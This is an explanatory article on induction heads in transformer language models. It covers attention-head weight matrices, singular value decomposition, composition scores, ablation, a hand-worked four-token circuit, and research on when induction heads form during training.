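# Induction heads and copying circuits, and what the singular vectors of attention-head weights reveal about them

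## Attention heads, their weight matrices and singular vectors

Induction heads are small parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions James Bond once and, some sentences later, comes to the word "James" again. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, points out that general statistics about the language are not enough to choose between Bond, Cameron and Brown as the next word. A model with induction heads still gives "Bond" a high probability, because "Bond" followed "James" earlier in the text. This also works on unfamiliar names. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* uses the example of a person whose name appears nowhere in the training data. The model is therefore applying a rule, roughly "find where the current word occurred before, and repeat what came next", rather than recalling a fact about Bond.

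The rule is simple enough that researchers have looked for it in the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. How do the weights carry it out? Does the information that "James" came just before "Bond" travel along one direction of the model's internal vectors, or many? And how much of a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt is due to this kind of copying? Understanding the answers requires some background, mostly in linear algebra.

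### Tokens and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. It first converts each token to a vector using the embedding, a lookup table with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers in this area often study GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its embedding vectors have 768 numbers each.

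The embedding is the starting value of a vector kept at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added, so information persists there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. This happens at every position in parallel, so the vector that starts out as "James" ends up as a prediction of the token after "James".

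Each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so only attention heads move information between positions, and in GPT-2 they move it only from earlier tokens to later ones. Any information about "Bond" that reaches the second "James" must therefore pass through some of these 144 heads.

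Directions in the residual stream can have meaning, but the individual numbers have none of their own, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the predictions unchanged. A feature here is a property of the text that the model uses and represents as a direction or a small subspace. Nanda's examples include "this token is the last one of 'Eiffel Tower'" and "this text is Python code". A later layer can read such a feature by taking a dot product with its direction. Nanda acknowledges that the notion is fuzzy and that features being directions is a hypothesis.

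Weight analyses usually simplify layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a variable scaling factor.

### What one head computes

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each map the residual-stream vector $x$ at a position from 768 numbers to 64, giving that position's query, key and value. The head scores how much position $i$ should take from an earlier position $j$ by computing the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and dividing it by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A softmax over all positions up to $i$ turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the 64 averaged numbers back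 to 768, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries, keys and values are intermediate products, and one can multiply them away. Before scaling, the attention score is

$$(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j,$$

and the output of the head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head moves from the attended position. In the James Bond case, the QK matrix of an induction head has to produce a high score between the second "James" and the first "Bond", and its OV matrix has to map the vector at "Bond" to one that raises the logit of "Bond".

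An attention head computes where to attend separately from what information to move, and this leads to errors. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", but what it moves from "keep" depends on "keep" alone, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

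Both matrices are 768 by 768, with about 590,000 entries, but each has rank at most 64, meaning that its possible outputs lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The OV matrix reduces its input to 64 numbers, and its output is the sum of the 64 columns of $W_O$ weighted by those numbers. The QK matrix has the same limit because it is also the product of a 768-by-64 and a 64-by-768 matrix. A head in GPT-2 small therefore reads its values from at most a twelfth of the dimensions of the residual stream and writes to at most a twelfth. Two heads can easily use separate subspaces and have no effect on each other, so if one head writes where another reads, that is a sign that training has connected them.

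The coordinates of the 64-dimensional space between $W_V$ and $W_O$ are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse leaves the OV matrix unchanged. Any sensible way of decomposing a head should therefore work on the product of the two matrices.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition does this. It writes any matrix $M$ as a sum

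$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

in which the vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ likewise, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are never negative. Each term of the sum is a component. When $M$ is an OV matrix, $v_k$ is the read direction of component $k$ and $u_k$ its write direction. The component measures how much of $v_k$ the incoming vector contains, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_k$, and writes so much of $u_k$.

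A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It has two components:

| Component | Read direction | Singular value | Write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (1, 0) |
| Second | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 | (0, 1) |

If the input is the vector (2, 1), its dot product with the first read direction is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the first component writes 2 × 10 = 20 units of (1, 0). Its dot product with the second is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the second component writes 5 units of (0, 1). The output is (20, 5), the same as multiplying the input by $M$ directly.

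Dropping the second component leaves a matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-one matrix is closer to $M$ in the sum of squared differences between entries. The squared entries of $M$ sum to 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125, which equals 10² + 5², so the first component accounts for 100 of the 125. The square root of the sum of squared entries is the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of a matrix's overall size.

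For an OV matrix in GPT-2 small, the sum has at most 64 components with a nonzero singular value. The sign of a singular vector has no meaning by itself, since flipping both the read and write directions leaves the component unchanged. When two singular values are equal, the decomposition determines only the plane their directions span. When they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the individual directions by a large angle.

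The names "read" and "write" also avoid confusion between papers that use different conventions. Elhage and colleagues multiply column vectors from the left, as above, so the write direction is the left singular vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors and writes the OV matrix as $W_V W_O$, as does much of the code in the field, so the write direction is the right singular vector. A QK matrix needs different names because it has two inputs and writes nothing into the residual stream. Each of its components has one singular vector on the query side and one on the key side.

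A singular vector is not necessarily a feature. The decomposition forces its directions to be perpendicular, but a model's features need not be, so whether singular vectors match features has to be tested empirically.

### How heads combine

A later head reads from the residual stream, which already includes the outputs of earlier heads. Two heads compose when the earlier head's output is an important part of what the later head reads. A head reads in three ways, so there are three kinds of composition. Nanda illustrates all three with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which the model should complete with "Paris".

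In query composition, the later head's queries are computed from the earlier output. For example, an earlier component has recorded at "in" that a place name should come next, which affects where the head attends from "in". In key composition, the keys are computed from the earlier output. Here an earlier component has marked "Tower" as the end of a proper noun, which draws the head's attention to "Tower". In value composition, the values are computed from the earlier output, so if "located in Paris" is already present at "Tower", the head moves it to "in". Induction heads rely mainly on key composition, with an earlier head that records at each token which token came before it.

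In value composition, two heads amount to a single head whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Composition through queries or keys changes the attention pattern and does not reduce to a single head in this way.

One can estimate composition from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

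$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

where the subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm. The version for queries uses the transpose of the QK matrix, and the version for values uses the later head's OV matrix. By default they subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would give.

Singular value decomposition shows what goes into this number. Let $\tau_b$ and $w_b$ be the singular values and write directions of the earlier head's OV matrix, and $\sigma_a$ and $r_a$ the singular values and key-side singular vectors of the later head's QK matrix. The square of the numerator is then

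$$\sum_{a,b} \sigma_a^2\, \tau_b^2\, (r_a \cdot w_b)^2,$$

a total over up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions. One perfectly matched pair can easily disappear in such a sum. If all the singular values are equal and the directions random, the score comes out at about 0.036; aligning one pair exactly lifts it only to about 0.039. Two heads could communicate along a single direction and their composition score would hardly show it, which is one reason for examining components separately.

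### Ablation

A head's weights show what it can do. To learn whether a model's predictions depend on the head, researchers use ablation, which means removing the head's contribution and measuring what changes. Zero ablation does this by setting the head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to test the 144 heads of Google's BERT model and found that most contributed little.

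Zero ablation is problematic because zero is not a neutral value for a head, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also stresses. Nanda imagines an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers may rely on it as a constant, so setting it to zero could break the model on every task, even though the activation hardly varies with the input. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over some set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes this as keeping the average and removing only the variation around it, while zero ablation removes both. However, mean ablation can give the head a value that no real input produces. For example, if the activations always lie on a circle, their average is the centre.

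In at least one direct comparison, the choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing the five heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6.

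Compensation by other heads is harder to deal with. Nanda notes that in GPT-2 small, ablating a head that copies a name into the prediction causes a backup head in a later layer to take over part of the copying. A small ablation effect may therefore only mean that other components compensated, although a large effect is still evidence that the head matters in the intact model.

### Two measures of in-context learning

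In-context learning is a model's improvement from using earlier parts of its input, with no change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers use the term for two things. Much of the later dispute about induction heads depends on which one an experiment measured.

The first is few-shot learning. The prompt shows worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case for the model to answer. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses ten example pairs and one query, and averages accuracy over 19 tasks.

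The second measure doesn't use a task. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and on ordinary text it falls as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th and average the result over many texts. They say the two positions are somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction, so that higher means better, and call the result the token-loss difference. If the average loss were 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference would be 0.4, and the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens would be about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$).

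Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, though they accept that it cannot isolate a particular ability. The distinction matters for copying because a text has usually repeated names and phrases by the 500th token, so a head that only continues repetitions will lower the loss there. Continuing repetitions does not help a model translate a word if the prompt has not shown its translation. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different phenomena, and they attribute few-shot accuracy mainly to function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate.

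## The two-layer model in which induction heads were found

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in deliberately simplified transformers, which had no feed-forward blocks and at most two layers. Each layer typically had twelve heads of 64 dimensions, which makes the residual stream as wide as GPT-2 small's. For any given attention weights, the logits of such an attention-only model are a sum of terms, one for each path from a token through the heads to the output, so one can multiply out the weights along a path and inspect the result. Omitting the feed-forward blocks is a large simplification, because they hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters.

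The one-layer models already did a lot of copying. In one, 10 of the 12 heads raised the logit of whatever token they attended to. But where these heads attended depended on fixed associations between tokens. For example, the tokenizer keeps " Ralph" with a leading space as a single token, but splits "Ralph" without the space, say after an opening quotation mark, into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This resembles induction, but it works only because the model learned a link between these particular tokens in training.

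In the two-layer model, composition scores indicated that the keys of a few second-layer heads read the output of one first-layer head. That first-layer head attended mainly to the preceding token, and less strongly to the current token and the one two back. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, for instance inside "Dursley" and "Potters", each of which is several tokens long.

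A famous paragraph is weak evidence, since the model may have seen it many times. Elhage and colleagues therefore also used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where language statistics cannot help. The second-layer heads still attended to the right tokens. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that this "looks a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm". Olsson and colleagues later used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit.

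### A worked example with four tokens

The circuit is easiest to follow in a model small enough to write down. The model below resembles a toy induction head that Taylor (2024) constructs by hand in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*. Its vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D. Each token is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0).

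The residual stream has twelve numbers, in three slots of four. The first slot, $t$, holds the current token. The second, $p$, is for the previous token, and the third, $n$, is for the next-token prediction. The embedding fills $t$ and leaves the other two slots at zero, and the unembedding reads only $n$.

The previous-token head sits in the first layer. It attends from every position to the one before, whatever the tokens are, and its OV matrix copies $t$ at that position into $p$ at the current one:

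$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry stands for a 4-by-4 block, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Columns correspond to the slots that the head reads, rows to the slots that it writes. The induction head sits in the second layer and has these two matrices:

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

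Its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j = 5\, t_i \cdot p_j$ (leaving out the division by the square root of the head's dimension). The score is 5 when the token at $i$ equals the token before $j$, and 0 otherwise. Here is what happens on the sequence A B C A, seen from the last A:

| Position | This token | Previous token | Score from the last A | Attention from the last A |
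|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (empty) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on B is $e^5 / (e^5 + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4 \approx 0.98$. The induction head then copies the attended tokens into the prediction slot in proportion to their attention, which gives B a logit of 0.98 and every other token a logit close to zero. The softmax converts these logits to a probability of only 0.47 for B. If the induction head's OV matrix were ten times as large, the probability would exceed 0.99.

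The induction head computes its keys from tokens shifted back by one place, which Elhage and colleagues call the central trick. The last A matches the A that the previous-token head wrote at position 2, but the vector at position 2 belongs to B, so the head copies B.

The empty slot at position 1 is a simplification. Softmax attention weights must sum to 1, and at the first position the previous-token head could only attend to that position itself. It would write A into the slot there, and the last A would then divide its attention almost equally between positions 1 and 2. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed avoid this because every text begins with a special token. An induction head also attends to this start token when the current token has not occurred before, and then adds almost nothing.

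The previous-token head's OV matrix has four singular values equal to 1 and eight equal to 0. In one singular value decomposition of this matrix, each of the four nonzero components reads one token from $t$ and writes the same token into $p$. But because the four nonzero singular values are equal, any other set of four perpendicular directions in $t$ works just as well, such as one that begins with ½(1, 1, −1, −1). The decomposition therefore identifies the slot but not the directions of individual tokens within it.

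One component is also not enough to run the circuit. Suppose the head kept only the component with direction ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which has the same value for A and B. The score from the last A would then be 1.25 at both position 2, where the previous token is A, and position 3, where it is B, so the head would attend to B and C equally. Adding a second component with direction ½(1, −1, 1, −1) would distinguish the four tokens, because each would score 2.5 with itself and 0 or −2.5 with the others. The head needs all four components only to produce the exact pattern of 5 for the same token and 0 for any other. A head in GPT-2 small has to handle about 50,000 tokens with at most 64 components, so its matching can only be approximate.

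The division of work between the two layers in the example also applies beyond four tokens. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward blocks are enough for induction. As in the example, the first layer pairs each token with the one before it, for which it needs only relative positions. The second layer then needs only the content of the vectors.

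### Measuring composition and copying

In the toy model, the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ has a Frobenius norm of 10, and the two matrices have norms of 10 and 2. The composition score for keys is therefore 10 / (10 × 2) = 0.5. The scores for queries and values are 0, so the induction head uses the previous-token head's output only for its keys. Elhage and colleagues at first reported the same for their trained model.

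A perfect connection scores only 0.5 because the score falls as the signal spreads over more directions. If both matrices have $r$ equal singular values and their directions match exactly, the score is $1/\sqrt{r}$. For a real head with all 64 dimensions in use, this is 0.125, compared with about 0.036 for random directions. A moderate composition score can therefore come from a connection that works very well but spreads the signal over many directions.

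Elhage and colleagues later corrected their composition diagram. Their software had reordered the matrices in each product to save time, which preserves the eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. By accident, the resulting number was especially sensitive to the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, that connection remains as important as before, but the diagram also shows two of the induction heads reading from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

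To test whether a head copies, Elhage and colleagues follow its effect from tokens to logits. This effect is given by the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. Its entries measure how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every token. An eigenvector of this matrix is a mixture of tokens that the matrix multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises its own logits. The mixture may be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as the different spellings of one word.

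A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, whereas copying requires positive ones. A convenient copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix. For a real model the map has about 2.5 billion entries, but at most 64 eigenvalues differ from zero, and one can compute them from a 64-by-64 matrix by multiplying the factors in a different order. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying and not proof, because individual tokens may still lower their own logits.

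In the toy model, the induction head's token-to-token map is the identity matrix, so its copying score is 1. The OV matrix alone would not show this, because it reads from one slot and writes to another, which makes all its eigenvalues zero. The previous-token head also moves tokens faithfully, but its token-to-token map is zero because the unembedding does not read the slot the head writes to.

The same idea applies to matching. The matrix $W_E^T W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and a token before the attended position. It equals $5I$ in the toy model. In the trained two-layer model, this matrix and the token-to-token OV map had strongly positive eigenvalues for all induction heads.

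Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their large key composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. They point out that a large composition score does not determine sign, so the product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, or equal numbers of both. The selection did not require the OV maps to be positive either. To check whether they had missed something in value composition, they also removed all paths through two successive OV matrices at once. The loss changed little, so virtual attention heads matter little in this model, even in total.

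### Why one attention layer is not enough

A head in the first layer computes its score from the embeddings of two tokens and their positions. In the sequence A B C A, the last A should attend to B because B follows an earlier A. That reason is absent in D B C A. But in a one-layer model, the vectors at B and at the last A are the same in both sequences, so the score between them is the same too. Olsson and colleagues explain that the score of an attended token cannot depend on the token before it unless an earlier head has recorded that previous token.

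They tested this explanation with "smeared key" models, in which the key at each position is a weighted average of the usual key and the key of the preceding position. Each head learns its own weight in training. The average gives each key the information about the preceding token that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the large gain from longer context that ordinary one-layer models lack.

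*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a sufficient two-layer transformer to solve the task by any method. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to compute something.

Alice holds a list of $n$ bits. Bob holds a number $i$ and wants to learn her $i$-th bit. Together they write a text of Alice's bits in which Bob puts a question mark token before the $i$-th bit and a blank token before each of the others. The text ends with another question mark. Applying induction to this text means predicting Alice's $i$-th bit as the next token.

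In a one-layer transformer, each head at the last position computes weighted sums over the text, and the terms from Alice's positions do not depend on Bob's tokens. Alice could add up her terms and send Bob the totals, and he could add his own terms and compute the answer. Alice does not know $i$, so her totals must carry all $n$ bits. The number of heads times their dimension times the numerical precision must therefore grow with the length of the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) likewise states that a one-layer transformer fails if its size grows more slowly than the length. The argument does not hold for two layers, because the first layer can already mix Bob's question mark into the vector at Alice's bit.

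*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even when the pattern to match is longer than one token, as long as its length is fixed. Earlier constructions with one head per layer needed three layers.

Two layers can also produce an induction head through query composition instead of key composition, as Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) describe in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*. A first-layer head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position back to the second. The induction head then uses this position in its query to attend to the next token, B. This version works only if the residual stream contains position information that a head can move. The models of Elhage and colleagues cannot use it because they add position information just before computing queries and keys, and never to the residual stream.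 *Induction heads—illustrated* adds that the query version seems to form less easily, though much of this depends on such details of the architecture.

### Redwood Research's replication

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained its own two-layer attention-only transformers and reliably found induction heads in them, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper.

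The researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating the head. For example, if ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, an idealised pattern that gives a loss of 3.005 recovers 99% of the difference. Making the previous-token head attend only to the preceding token also recovered 99%, so the head's name describes its attention almost completely.

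The induction head was less simple. Making it attend only to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the form A B … A recovered about 65% of the effect of its attention pattern. The head also matched two tokens in a row, as in A B C … A B, and including these longer matches recovered a further 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

The weights matched the account more closely. Key composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK matrix. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped it back to the ordinary token embedding, much as the slots do in the worked example. The induction head's OV matrix copied tokens, but also somewhat increased the predictions of tokens with similar meanings.

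*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* later applied a more demanding test. Causal scrubbing replaces a model's activations with activations from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement should not matter, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Redwood's researchers began with a simple hypothesis like the one above, again for a two-layer attention-only model. They confirmed which components and computations were important, but did not find a description that was fully specific or fully understandable to a person.

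*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found the same arrangement as in the two-layer model in a minimal copying task, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. In larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), additional layers and feed-forward blocks make the induction mechanism more complex.

### Blending contexts of different lengths

When an induction head matches more than one token, as in Redwood's models, its context can partly match several earlier places. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show what the head does in this case, for a simple kind of data, in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last few tokens. Every sequence had its own probabilities, so the model had to estimate them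 from the sequence itself.

Earlier analyses had assumed that attention weights become so extreme that only exact matches count. Under this assumption, the circuit counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current context and gives zero probability to anything that has not followed it. Classical n-gram models, which predict text from counts of short token sequences, had the same problem. Their designers solved it by smoothing, for example by mixing in predictions from shorter contexts.

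At finite attention weights, the induction circuit does such mixing without any extra parts. In the worked example, the last A attended to B with a weight of 0.98 and spread the rest over the other positions. This is the same as giving a weight of 0.974 to the prediction that B follows A, as it did before, and a weight of 0.026 to a prediction based on the frequency of each token in the text so far. With a match score of 2 instead of 5, these weights would be 0.615 and 0.385.

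For contexts of two tokens, D'Angelo and colleagues use two first-layer heads to copy the previous token and the one before it into separate slots. The induction head adds $\beta$ to a position's score for each of the two tokens that matches, so its attention to that position is proportional to $e^{2\beta}$ for a full match, $e^{\beta}$ for a partial match and 1 for none. If $\beta = 2$, a full match counts as much as 7.4 partial ones. Full matches therefore dominate the prediction unless they are too rare to outweigh the partial ones.

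Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a standard method for n-gram models, also mixes contexts of different lengths, but with weights fixed in advance. In the transformer, the mixture depends on how many matches the current text contains. It also includes cases where the older token matches but the more recent one does not, which Jelinek–Mercer smoothing leaves out.

The start token provides a second kind of smoothing. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, its vector is an even mixture of all tokens, so any attention it receives adds the same small amount to every token's count. This prevents zero probabilities even if the head otherwise attends only to exact matches. It also suggests that attention to the start token sometimes affects the head's output.

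Trained transformers behaved as the construction predicts. D'Angelo and colleagues included a standard model with feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation, and its heads showed the same two stages. On data where contexts ending in the same token tend to have similar continuations, the trained models predicted better than smoothing with any of the fixed added counts the researchers tried. The hand-built circuit matched the trained models with only two trainable numbers, the match scores for the more recent and the older token. The trained models gave more weight to the recent token, which makes sense for such data, though no one has yet proved that this is optimal. The experiments used a vocabulary of five tokens, and they show what the circuit can do and what models learn in a controlled setting. They don't establish how much of the unexplained quarter in Redwood's models is due to this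 kind of blending.

### Induction in both directions

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps, and their heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only models of this kind and ordinary next-token models of the same size on the same data.

The ordinary circuit cannot work here unchanged, because an induction head in a next-token model matches the current token against previous tokens, and at a masked position the current token is always the same mask symbol. The query must therefore come from the neighbouring tokens. Suppose X A Y occurs somewhere in the text and the model has to fill the gap in X [mask] Y. In the two-layer models, one first-layer head records the token to the left of each position and another records the token to the right. Induction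 heads in the second layer then compare the records at the mask with those at other positions. In the notation of the worked example, the score depends on $p_i \cdot p_j$ instead of $t_i \cdot p_j$, so the circuit uses query composition as well as key composition.

Catruna and Radoi confirmed this from the weights. They split the score between the mask and the correct source token into contributions from each pair of earlier components. The largest contribution always came from the same neighbour head on both the query and key sides. It ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, and every other contribution was below 2.4.

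They measured induction on random tokens as the gain in log probability from repeating a sequence. One-layer diffusion and next-token models both stayed near zero. In the two-layer diffusion models, the gain was 4.13 when the source came before the mask and 4.07 when it came after, so the circuit works about equally well in both directions. When only the nearby tokens on the left were visible, the diffusion models gained 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the next-token models. The diffusion models reached 4.39 when both sides were visible, so their advantage comes from the additional context rather than a better mechanism on either side.

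Ablating either the left-neighbour or the right-neighbour head lowered the score by about 2. In a further experiment, one earlier passage matched the mask's context only on the left and supported answer A, while another matched it only on the right and supported B. The models gave both answers nearly equal probability, and removing one neighbour head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the other head.

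For this weight analysis, Catruna and Radoi removed layer normalisation from the small trained models and briefly retrained them. On a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit, as a copying head should. Over the whole vocabulary, however, the head they examined gave the attended token the highest logit for only about one token in five. The circuit may look different in large diffusion models with feed-forward blocks.

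## When induction heads form in training and which abilities form with them

Examining a finished model does not reveal when its induction heads formed or what else changed at the time, so Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from small one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by the token-loss difference. Nobody could multiply out the weights of the larger models the way Elhage and colleagues had for two-layer models, so most of the evidence was indirect and came from how the models developed during training.

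### The bump in the loss curve

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It then stayed there until the end of training. The final value was about the same in small and large models, although larger models predict text better overall.

Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues detected them with a test on repeated random tokens, giving every head a prefix-matching score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would copy. In one-layer models, no head ever scored high, and the token-loss difference stayed small.

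The ordinary training loss also briefly fell more steeply, which left a small bump in its curve, the only part that was not convex. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to be visible in a loss averaged over all the text, but copying affects many. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as a model that relies on induction heads would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

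### Six lines of evidence

The simultaneous change is the first of six lines of evidence that Olsson and colleagues give, and it is only correlational. More than three quarters of the final token-loss difference appears in the window, but the researchers advise against crediting induction heads with that share, for several reasons. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two separate events could look like one. The two changes may also have a common cause. Perhaps the model learns at this point to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads and other circuits possible. Finally, a constant token-loss difference does not mean that the mechanism stays the same, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and the same gain is harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

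At least one other change in attention happens at a different time from the formation of induction heads. Many heads in trained models put much of their attention on the first token of the text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared when this pattern and induction emerge in models of about a billion parameters. In the models trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, one took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to emerge as the other, and one rose gradually while the other jumped sharply. Other circuits may still form together with induction heads.

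The second line of evidence comes from models with smeared keys, which gave one-layer models the gain from longer context that they otherwise lack and made the gain appear earlier in deeper models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that this experiment adds to ablation because removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point, not that the head's formation produced the ability. With smeared keys, the researchers changed when induction heads could form, and the timing of the gain changed too. However, smeared keys could also help other circuits that need the preceding token, and the effect was weaker evidence in large models, which can form induction heads without smeared keys.

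*What Survives the Reset* (2026) started some models from the weights of a donor model that had already trained on 100 million words. With an English donor, the new model formed induction heads sooner than a baseline trained from scratch. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 30% better while the baseline still had no induction heads. This advantage shrank to a few per cent as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words into training. But a donor trained on artificial bracket sequences also gave an advantage, which peaked at about 15% before any model had induction heads, so some of the early improvement has other causes. The donor also influenced which heads became induction heads. Three runs from the English donor used almost the same four heads, while three baseline runs used twelve in total, with no overlap.

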